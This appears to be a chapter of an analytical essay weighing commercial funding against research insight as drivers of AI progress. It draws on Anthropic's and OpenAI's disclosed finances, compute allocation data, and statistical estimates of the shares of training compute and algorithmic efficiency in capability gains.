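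Investors in these firms are betting that the existing approach is incomplete, and they pay much more for particular people than for machines. Thinking Machines, a neolab of this kind, raised $2 billion before it had released anything. These bets suggest that insight matters, but they are also attempts to buy it. Leonis compares the firms with biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before they can sell a product. A useful discovery about language models, however, can reach paying customers within months, which makes it rational to fund even quite improbable research. Investors are therefore funding ideas for their commercial prospects, as the commercial reinvestment account would predict.

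The valuations are poor evidence about research because they reflect what investors think other investors will pay. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for his company Ineffable Intelligence with no product and no plan to release one soon. According to 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Forbes article, early investors put in $11 million at one price, and about a month later a larger group paid more than 70 times as much per share. Some funds had missed investing in OpenAI and Anthropic and didn't want to miss the next such company. Others could hope to resell their shares while enthusiasm lasted.

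The neolabs' results will be much better evidence than their fundraising. If progress needs rare ideas that money can't buy on demand, investors will lose most of the $94 billion, and one or two firms, not necessarily the richest, will matter a great deal. If money can buy ideas at a fairly steady rate, many of the firms should produce useful results, roughly in proportion to their budgets. In the summer of 2026 it was too early to tell, since most of the firms had shown outsiders very little.

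### Missing failures

All the cases above are successes, and people remember them because they succeeded. Suppose 100 laboratories each spend $800 million and five make an important discovery. Each discovery costs $16 billion on average, but a historian who studies only the five winners will report $800 million, because that figure leaves out what the other 95 spent.

Failed investments leave some traces when the company is large enough. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion in 2022 when it gave up on Argo AI, a developer of self-driving cars. Failed ideas leave fewer traces. In 2017 Hinton promoted capsule networks as a successor to convolutional networks, which they never displaced. That failure is easy to find out about because Hinton is famous, but a graduate student who spent 2017 on an equally clever design that didn't work probably published nothing. Companies also have good reasons to keep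 quiet when a large training run fails.

Case histories are also biased towards large ideas, such as the transformer, that have a name, a date and a list of inventors. They tend to leave out small improvements to data cleaning and chip scheduling, even if hundreds of these together achieved as much. This tends to make progress look more uneven than it was.

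## Who has paid for AI research, and with what money

A company's accounts include the money it spent on failures, which histories of successful projects leave out. They also record where the money came from, which can help distinguish the three versions of the commercial reinvestment explanation: revenue put back into research, investment in expectation of revenue, and subsidy from an owner's other businesses. For years outsiders had to rely mostly on leaks. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prepared to sell shares on the stock market, and American law required it to publish its financial results in a document called an S-1.

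### Spending since 2012

Few companies report what they spend on AI research, so the table's last column uses the nearest available figure, the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. This spending also covers warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers.

| Period | Research spending | Revenue from AI products | Outside capital | Capital spending of the four companies |
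|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–19 | DeepMind's costs reached about $900 million in 2019; OpenAI spent tens of millions a year | Almost none from outside customers | OpenAI: about $130 million in donations, $1 billion from Microsoft | From about $10 billion to $70 billion a year |
| 2020–22 | OpenAI's total costs were about $545 million in 2022 | OpenAI: $28 million in 2022 | Anthropic: $700 million; OpenAI: reportedly $2 billion more from Microsoft | From about $95 billion to $150 billion a year |
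| 2023–24 | OpenAI used about $5 billion of research compute in 2024 | In 2024, OpenAI: $3.7 billion; Anthropic: $0.4 billion | OpenAI: reportedly $10 billion from Microsoft, then a $6.6 billion round; Anthropic: $8 billion pledged by Amazon | From about $150 billion to $230 billion a year |
| 2025–26 | Anthropic used about $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025; OpenAI's research expense was $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025 | In 2025, OpenAI: $13.1 billion; Anthropic: $4.6 billion, then $33.2 billion in nine months of 2026 | Anthropic: $95 billion in 2026 alone | About $400 billion in 2025, and more in 2026 |

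In the first period, DeepMind's revenue came from other companies in the Alphabet group. The group also covered DeepMind's losses and in 2019 forgave it a debt of £1.1 billion. Most of the four companies' capital spending at the time was unrelated to neural networks. The companies were building data centres for search, video and online shopping, and AI researchers could use some of the machines.

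Anthropic started in 2021, when language models earned "practically zero", according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). Several of its early backers wanted to influence how AI turned out, though they may also have hoped for a profit. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, led the first round of $124 million, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research took part, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Most of the next round came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed a few months later.

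The sums in the last row are far larger than the others. According to Sacra, Anthropic raised its $95 billion in two rounds within four months. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

### Anthropic's revenue and its research bill

| Year | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | All operating costs | Revenue as a share of compute | Revenue as a share of all costs |
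|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | not published | 9% | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | about $2.4 billion | $3.4 billion | 16% | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $12.7 billion | 63% | 36% |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $34.5 billion | 177% | 96% |

Revenue figures up to 2025 come from the S-1, as reported in PPC Land's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). The 2023 compute figure comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The costs for 2024 and 2025 come from Dina's *We must pay Google the difference* (2026), which relays what Reuters found in a draft of the filing. The 2026 totals are from Sacra.

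None of these columns is research spending. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists the main expenses for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Research accounts for some of the first two, but so does serving customers. It is still possible to set limits on how much research the revenue could have paid for. Leaving salaries aside for the moment,

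share of research compute covered = (revenue − serving cost) / (total compute − serving cost)

Anthropic's customers could have paid for at most 9 percent of its research compute in 2023 and at most 16 percent in 2024. These figures are revenue divided by total compute spending. They are upper limits because subtracting the cost of serving customers from both amounts lowers the ratio when revenue is smaller than compute spending.

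Epoch AI used reports in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. After the cost of serving customers, about $1.9 billion of their payments remained, enough to cover 46 percent of the research compute. But Anthropic also had to pay for salaries, sales and other expenses. If it had paid those expenses first, it would have had no revenue left for research compute, because its operating loss of $8.06 billion was almost twice the cost of that compute.

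This changed in 2026, when customers' money could have covered essentially all of Anthropic's research, including researchers' pay. Over the first nine months, revenue fell short of all operating costs by only $1.26 billion, and those costs included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. According to Sacra, operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash, compared with a net outflow of $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Part of this improvement may be temporary, since Anthropic attributed some of the first-half gain to the timing of customers' payments and of its own payments to suppliers.

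Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026), about 13 times its total revenue from 2023 through 2025. It didn't need the money for current bills. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from this that the company had spent very little. That is true of the net total, but it understates the importance of the early investment. Anthropic lost about $11 billion on operations in 2024 and 2025 alone, and without investors to cover those losses it would probably have had no product to sell in 2026.

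The new money backs commitments to future spending. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic had committed by November to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of this is due within a year, while in the third quarter Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of roughly $40 billion a year. Many of its customers can leave at any time, and if demand falls, investors will pay for the chips. Anthropic's next generation of models therefore still depends on what investors expect, even though customers' payments have caught up with its current costs.

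### OpenAI

OpenAI has published less. In 2022 its revenue of $28 million covered about 5 percent of its costs. In 2024 it reportedly earned $3.7 billion and lost about $5 billion, so revenue covered about 43 percent of costs. Its audited statement for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, lists revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Revenue had more than tripled since 2024 but covered a slightly smaller share of costs, 38 percent, although the two years' figures may not count costs the same way.

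The only separate figure for research covers the first half of 2025, when OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development and took in $4.3 billion in revenue. Even if serving more than half a billion people had cost nothing, that revenue would have paid for 64 percent of the research. OpenAI was therefore in much the same position as Anthropic in 2025, at nearly three times the scale.

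Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion went to Microsoft, an investor in the company and its largest supplier of compute, so some of Microsoft's investment comes back to it as sales. Amazon and Google likewise own shares in Anthropic and rent it computers, and Amazon raised the book value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. People often call this circular, and it does make the industry's revenue look larger than the amount that outside customers pay. But the chips still had to be bought, and Microsoft bought them mostly with earnings from office software and ordinary cloud services. The apparent outside investment in OpenAI is therefore partly a subsidy from Microsoft's other businesses, like the one Google gave DeepMind.

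### How companies divide their compute

Of the uses of compute, experiments matter most here, because they are how a company looks for new methods.

Epoch AI's figures split compute spending between research and serving customers at three companies. Anthropic used 60 percent of its compute spending for research in 2025. MiniMax used 79 percent and Z.ai 95 percent in the parts of 2025 covered by the accounts that these two Chinese developers published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Their percentages were higher mostly because they had fewer customers to serve. In half a year, Z.ai earned $27 million and spent $183 million on research compute, so it relied almost wholly on investors.

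These figures do not separate final training runs from experiments, but an earlier Epoch AI estimate does so for OpenAI in 2024. It estimates that the company spent about $7 billion on compute, including $5 billion on research, and that the final training runs of the models it released cost less than $1 billion. More than four-fifths of the research compute spending therefore went to experiments, unreleased models, and preparatory work such as generating training data. Public discussion of compute usually leaves out this spending and concerns only the size of the final run. If experiments reliably produce better methods, OpenAI was buying ideas on a large scale, but the spending figures cannot show how many of the experiments produced useful knowledge.

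Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin allow a rough division of its $9.9 billion compute bill for the quarter that ended in September 2026 between serving customers and research. Research & Development World cites SemiAnalysis estimates that the gross margin on serving Anthropic's models, the part of the price left after paying for the computing, had risen from 38 to more than 70 percent by May, and later exceeded 85 percent for one model. Serving customers would have cost about $5.1 billion at a 70 percent margin, or $2.5 billion at 85 percent. That leaves $4.8 billion to $7.3 billion for research, or 48 to 74 percent of the bill, so Anthropic probably spent more on research compute in those three months than in the whole of 2025. Even the lower figure could be too high, because Anthropic was renting some of its computers at unusually high prices.

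### Did revenue come first?

If reinvested revenue drives research, revenue should rise before research spending does. Subtracting Anthropic's published totals from one another gives its revenue and compute costs for seven consecutive quarters.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.57 |
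| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.39 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Investors paid first. Anthropic's revenue did not exceed its compute bill until the first quarter of 2026, five years after the company began. The simplest reinvestment account would not predict how little the growth rate of compute spending then changed. The table shows that spending grew 3.1-fold in the three quarters up to the end of 2025 and 3.3-fold in the next three, although revenue had gone up more than eightfold.

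One reason is that Anthropic sought more computing capacity than cloud companies were willing to supply, as Franzen noted from the filing. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It even agreed to pay SpaceX, whose sister business makes a rival model, $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis. Much of the compute it used in 2026 must also have been ordered before the revenue arrived. So the jump in revenue shows up mainly in the $895 billion of commitments, and any effect on research will come later.

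One can also estimate k, the number of dollars that each dollar of spending brings in for the next round. Anthropic's operating costs were $3.4 billion in 2024, and in 2025 it had $1.9 billion of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. So k was at most about 0.6, too low for the cycle to last without investors' money. Anthropic then spent $12.7 billion in 2025 and took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If serving customers took 30 to 40 percent of that revenue, and sales costs and partners' commissions took another 20 percent, about their share in the first half of the year, then $13 billion to $17 billion remained. That puts k between 1.05 and 1.3, not counting the last quarter of 2026.

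On this rough measure, Anthropic's cycle began to sustain itself in 2026, though that may not last. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and that lower prices and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the two. The estimate is also an average over all spending, and the last billion dollars probably brought in less than the average.

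Each period therefore supports a different version of the argument that money drove AI progress. From 2012 to 2019, subsidies funded the research, with some charity at OpenAI, and reinvested AI revenue played a negligible part. From 2020 to 2024, the money came mainly from investors who expected future returns. They paid for nearly everything at Anthropic and well over half at OpenAI, though much of their money came from the other businesses of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Investors' expectations still explain the funding in 2025. Reinvested AI revenue supports the argument only in 2026, and so far the published accounts show such reinvestment only at Anthropic.

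The AI industry as a whole does not yet earn enough from AI to fund its own investment. Brookhart and colleagues put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion a year in July 2026, roughly a tenth of the yearly capital spending on AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres last for years and their owners also earn money from AI in other ways, such as better-aimed advertising, but these corrections are too small to close the gap. Companies are paying for the chips that researchers will use in 2027 mainly with borrowing and the profits of older businesses, in the hope that AI will earn the money back.

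### How fast compute is growing

By You's estimate, compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Because chips also improve, a dollar buys perhaps 30 to 40 percent more computation each year, so the computation available to these companies grows faster than their spending.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2010. Its figures for recent models are less certain because the leading American companies stopped publishing the size of their training runs. Total spending and the size of the largest run also don't have to rise together. A company can triple its compute in a year and train its next model with no more compute than the last one if it uses the new chips for experiments or for serving customers.

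The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to another Epoch AI estimate, more slowly than the leading laboratories' compute. The laboratories could outgrow it because they started with a small share. Epoch AI says that most AI compute still goes to other users, and that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI take more of it. This can't go on for long. If a company has 10 percent of the world's AI compute and increases its compute fivefold a year while the world's stock triples, it will own all of it in four and a half years.

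After that, the laboratories could grow only as fast as factories and power stations allow. Goldman Sachs expects capital spending on AI to total about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, according to Research & Development World. That averages $1.3 trillion a year, not much above the present rate. If the forecast is right, the supply of new chips will soon grow by tens of percent a year instead of multiplying. Progress would then slow noticeably if compute sets its pace, and less if ideas do, so the late 2020s may test the two explanations better than the boom has.

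### What the accounts cannot show

Spending can follow ideas as easily as lead to them. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion that May. Over much of this time, sales of its coding agent, Claude Code, were growing quickly. They passed $1 billion a year in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Inter Capital. The company's total revenue was running at $4 billion a year in July 2025 and above $9 billion in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Money may have produced the capability, but it is equally possible that researchers found out how to train models on programming tasks and investors put in money because the results impressed them.

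The order of events doesn't show whether reinvestment or insight better explains the pace of progress, because investors look ahead. They may invest before revenue arrives, in response to an idea from the year before. A cleaner test needs funding or chip supply to change for reasons unrelated to how promising the research looks. A sharp rise in interest rates might provide one, and American limits on chip exports to China come fairly close. The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI don't provide such a test, because both companies have had more money every year.

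Comparisons between companies are also inexact because companies may count revenue differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales cost. OpenAI reportedly counts only its own share of what Microsoft sells. On a $100 sale with a $20 commission, the first method gives revenue of $100 and the second gives $80, though the amount left for research is the same.

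Headline losses are a worse measure of spending. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, not from spending on things like chips or salaries. Even careful estimates of spending can be wrong. Epoch AI used the company's late-2025 projections to estimate its total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, and expected the final figure to be close. The figure in the S-1 was $12.65 billion, perhaps because the projections left out pay in shares. Epoch's estimate for compute was much closer, at $6.8 billion against a reported $7.33 billion.

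Financial accounts also have a deeper bias that better bookkeeping would not remove. They record what a company paid for something rather than how much it contributed to progress, and the recorded cost of an idea is whatever its inventor earned that year. The transformer appears in Google's accounts as part of eight salaries and a small amount of computer time, while a failed training run may appear as tens of millions of dollars. Anyone who judges causes by their cost will therefore conclude that compute explains nearly all progress, whether or not it does.

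## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute and software

Statistical studies avoid the accounts' bias towards expensive causes, because they weigh each cause by its effect on what models can do. An analyst records the release date, training compute and test scores of many models, then works out how much of the improvement compute can explain and calls the rest software progress.

### From test scores to a rate of progress

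The simplest version fits one equation to all the models at once:

capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + g × years since the reference date

Here b is the number of points a model gains from ten times more compute, and g is the number it gains from coming out a year later with the same compute. To express g as a gain in efficiency, one asks how much extra compute would have bought the same number of points. The answer is a factor of 10^(g/b), and the equation can then take this form:

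capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute × 10^(years × g/b))

The expression in the brackets is effective compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and a year's delay adds 7.8 points with compute held fixed, then efficiency grows by a factor of 10^0.78, or about 6, each year.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency grows sixfold, so effective compute grows thirtyfold. The logarithms of 5 and 6 are 0.70 and 0.78, which add up to 1.48. Compute therefore accounts for 0.70/1.48, or about 47 percent, of the growth on a log scale, and software for about 53 percent. Shares calculated this way are not very sensitive to the efficiency estimate. Software's share would still be 41 percent if efficiency grew threefold a year, and only 65 percent if it grew twentyfold.

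Robert Solow applied the same logic to the American economy in 1957. He subtracted the contribution of additional capital from the growth in output per hour of work and attributed the remainder, about seven-eighths of the growth, to technical change. Such a remainder includes everything the analyst did not measure, and economists spent decades identifying the components of Solow's remainder.

This method cannot easily separate b from g because compute has risen steadily over time. If every developer had increased its compute exactly fivefold each year, no statistical technique could separate them. The estimate therefore depends on models that depart from the trend, especially small models released late. Many of those were trained partly on the output of larger models, a technique called distillation, but analysts usually count only the small model's own training compute. As a result, they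 record some of the larger model's compute as software progress.

### Estimates for models in general

The usual source for historical estimates is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, which used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It measured how well the models predicted text and covered only pretraining, the first stage of training. It found that the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of about 3 a year, but that growth in compute contributed even more than algorithms to progress over the period.

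Individual tests are awkward for measuring long periods, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 tests into one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assumed that

score of model m on test b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the test's difficulty, α_b how sharply scores rise with capability on that test, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer then found the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. GPT-4 came out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best available model improved by about 0.55 a year.

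This scale uses no information about dates or compute, so relating it to compute afterwards is not circular. Using their main method, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grew about sixfold a year, but results ranged from twofold to 50-fold depending on the family of models. An ordinary regression on their data gave 20-fold, and a direct comparison of models gave tenfold. The choice of method therefore mattered about as much as the choice of study.

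In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho compared all these estimates and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess, including the later stages of training, was 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Comparing two models directly, without a regression, supports the lower part of that range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimated from this difference a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

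The last column below is the share that each estimate would give software if training compute grew fivefold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–23 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | 41% (20 to 72%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 times (2 to 40) | 41% (30 to 70%) |
| ECI study, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 times (2 to 50) | 53% (30 to 71%) |
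| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 59% (30 to 71%) |

The central estimates suggest a roughly even split between compute and software. Their ranges include everything from mostly compute to mostly software, so the difference between a share of 41 percent and one of 59 percent gives little support for strong conclusions.

### Catching up with an existing capability

Estimates are much higher for a narrower quantity, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Its author, Aaron Scher, used models from 2023 to 2025, with compute estimates from Epoch AI and test scores from Artificial Analysis. For each level of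 capability, Scher picked out every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to those models.

The main objection is that some of these lines start with inefficient models. Critics pointed to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. If the first model to reach a capability level used compute inefficiently, any competent successor will make progress seem very fast. At one level, the line implied a gain of about 30,000 times a year. Scher noted that Grok 3 came out only about a week before a more efficient rival and would not have been on the graph if the order had been reversed. Removing it lowers the figure to about 3,300 times a year, which is still implausibly high. But three lower levels, whose lines include neither of the disputed models,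 gave 16 to 26 times a year, so the objection weakens the high estimates more than the low ones.

Short intervals cause the same problem elsewhere. Ho notes in a review for Epoch AI that GPT-5 followed xAI's Grok 4 by about a month, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 244 million times a year (5^12).

Later models may also have been trained more on the kinds of questions in the tests, or on the test questions themselves. Many of them had reasoning training, and the compute used for it is poorly documented.

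Even a correct catch-up figure should not go into the calculation of shares. Distillation lets a developer reproduce a strong model cheaply, but somebody has to train the strong model first, so a 60-fold annual gain in copying is compatible with a much smaller gain at the frontier. The catch-up rate helps predict how soon a poorer company can match today's best model, as DeepSeek nearly did with o1, but it is of little use for predicting how soon anyone will surpass that model.

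### Unequal laboratories

The economics researcher Parker Whitfill found a more serious problem that also affects the ordinary estimates. An equation with only compute and time assumes that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date. But some have better methods and data than others, which can bias the result in either direction.

In the earlier example, tenfold compute is truly worth 10 points and a year of software progress 7.8, so efficiency grows sixfold a year. Suppose one laboratory uses ten times as much compute as another in both years. If the laboratory with more compute also has better software, worth another 5 points, the analyst sees a gap of 15 points and credits all of it to compute. This overstates the effect of compute, so a smaller increase in compute seems enough to match a year of software progress, and the estimated efficiency gain falls to 10^(7.8/15),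 or 3.3 times. If the laboratory with more compute instead has software that is 5 points worse, the gap is only 5 points and the estimated gain rises to 10^(7.8/5), or 36 times.

According to Ho's review for Epoch AI, Whitfill argued that growth might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimated. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If the factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, a measured software gain of 6 times a year would shrink to 1.2 times, and software's share would drop from 53 to 11 percent if compute grows fivefold a year.

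Laboratories can differ about tenfold in how much compute they need to reach the same performance. The post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short description, Gopher matched the newer models' score with about a tenth of the compute. An analyst who had only these models and ignored who made them would conclude that the field had become ten times less efficient in two years.

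### The study by Mertens and colleagues

The obvious remedy is to give every developer its own term in the equation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional fields. They converted each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong, and fitted

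log-odds = constant + compute effect + period effect + developer effect + remainder

There were three periods of nine to twelve months. Ten large developers had their own terms, and the other developers fell into three groups by average model size. The remainder is whatever distinguishes one model from others by the same developer.

Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 to about 69 percent of questions right. Models in the last period needed 7.5 times less compute to do as well as models in the first, regardless of developer. The periods' midpoints are about nineteen months apart, so shared software progress was roughly 3.5 times a year. This is close to the lower estimates above, although the method answers much of Whitfill's criticism. It doesn't answer all of it because it treats each developer's advantage as fixed, so if one laboratory's methods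 improved faster than everyone else's, the extra progress ends up in the remainder.

Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the small developers and that Microsoft used it 60.5 times as efficiently. Microsoft is best known in this field for Phi, a series of small models trained heavily on text that larger models had written. The study counts such teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce", so some of Microsoft's advantage probably came from compute that another company had paid for. Within a single company, after allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

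The researchers first estimated how much of the variation between models each factor explained. Compute explained 32 percent across all 809 models and 45 percent among models from the large developers. Developer effects explained about 14 percent in the full sample, and shared progress explained no more than 10 percent in any sample. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample was specific to individual models.

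The study's best-known result concerns only the best models. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in the first period, and 88 percent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the last. Mertens and colleagues summarise this as compute explaining 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier. They also calculate that growth in compute is enough to account for the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

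The result is the opposite below the frontier. The compute that large developers needed to score 15 percent, after correcting for guessing, fell about 50-fold during the study. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Over 26 months, the longest the interval could have been, these are gains of about 6-fold and 60-fold a year, so the study supports either the moderate estimates or the extreme ones, depending on whether small developers are included.

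The frontier result warrants more caution than the rest because it depends heavily on two models. The study estimates that the top models' compute rose nearly 5,000-fold in nineteen months. If the frontier really grew that much, compute would account for about 81 percent of the combined contribution of compute and shared progress, since the logarithm of 5,000 is 3.7 and that of 7.5 is 0.88. But Epoch AI estimates much slower growth, with the compute of the largest runs increasing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute would have grown about 11-fold over the nineteen months, and its share would be 55 percent.

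Part of the discrepancy comes from using Llama 2 as the starting point. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a far stronger model, in March 2023, and outsiders estimate that it used about 25 times as much compute. The end point, GPT-4.5, is also doubtful. Llama 2's published size and amount of training text imply about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at around 4 × 10^27, but OpenAI has never published a figure. GPT-4.5 was also not clearly the best model of its time, since the ECI study ranks the earlier o1 well above it, at 2.28 against 2.09. Compute was probably the largest single cause of frontier progress in those years, but 80 to 90 percent looks too high for the frontier as a whole.

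### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published its record of pretraining loss since the first Claude, a kind of evidence that outsiders had lacked. The record appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer. The article is mainly about which measurements companies might use to limit their own progress. But Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capability in recent years, and that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

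According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that the figure was much lower in many cases. People outside the company had usually overestimated it. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, provided nothing slowed its internal research.

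The disclosure substantially corrected outside estimates. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), said he had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, at least three times the new ceiling. Anthropic's figure is more surprising because it also includes the later stages of training. But Nesov noted that "most" allows exceptions and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more, so the disclosure doesn't show that the best model of 2026 was a small training run.

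Anthropic's records also show capability rising without any improvement in pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released over eight months, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports. OpenAI's models follow the same pattern. GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical losses, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different texts and that their models took the tests under different conditions. The comparisons above are safer because each is within one company.

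The improvement came mostly from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. In their regressions, Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from a model's size and the length of its training text, a formula that leaves out reinforcement learning. For a model like o3, the method would count both the new idea and the compute used for reinforcement learning as software.

### How far both findings can hold

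Much of the apparent conflict between Kaplan and the MIT study disappears once differences between models are separated from growth over time. If every laboratory published its methods immediately, all of them would have the same software on any given day, and compute would explain all of the differences between their models. If those shared methods also improved tenfold each year while every laboratory's budget stayed the same, software would explain all of the growth. This is why shared progress could raise efficiency 7.5-fold in the MIT data and still explain so little of the variation between models.

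The frontier result is harder to reconcile because it compares an early model with a late one, and so measures growth. Compute may have been more important in 2023 than in 2026. The MIT data end in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming standard, whereas Kaplan wrote after a year in which they had been central to the work. Ho observes in a review for Epoch AI that capabilities had kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

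Errors in the compute estimates matter even more, because the method assumes the estimates are correct. In the example where effective compute grows 30-fold in a year, compute grows fivefold and software efficiency sixfold. If the newer model used only a quarter of the compute the analyst assumed, compute grew by a factor of just 1.25. Software efficiency must then have grown 24-fold, which raises software's share from 53 to 93 percent. An error as large as Nesov's can therefore turn a roughly even split into one where either compute or software accounts for nearly all the growth.

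Anthropic's account carries more weight on this point because the company knows its own compute and can measure efficiency more directly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how a company would probably do this. For example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. From its records of how the 2025 methods improved with scale, it calculates that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to do as well. The efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3 times. This comparison involves no other laboratory, so it avoids Whitfill's problem. The result can still depend on the size of the run, because some innovations help more at larger scales. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside companies come from calculations like this.

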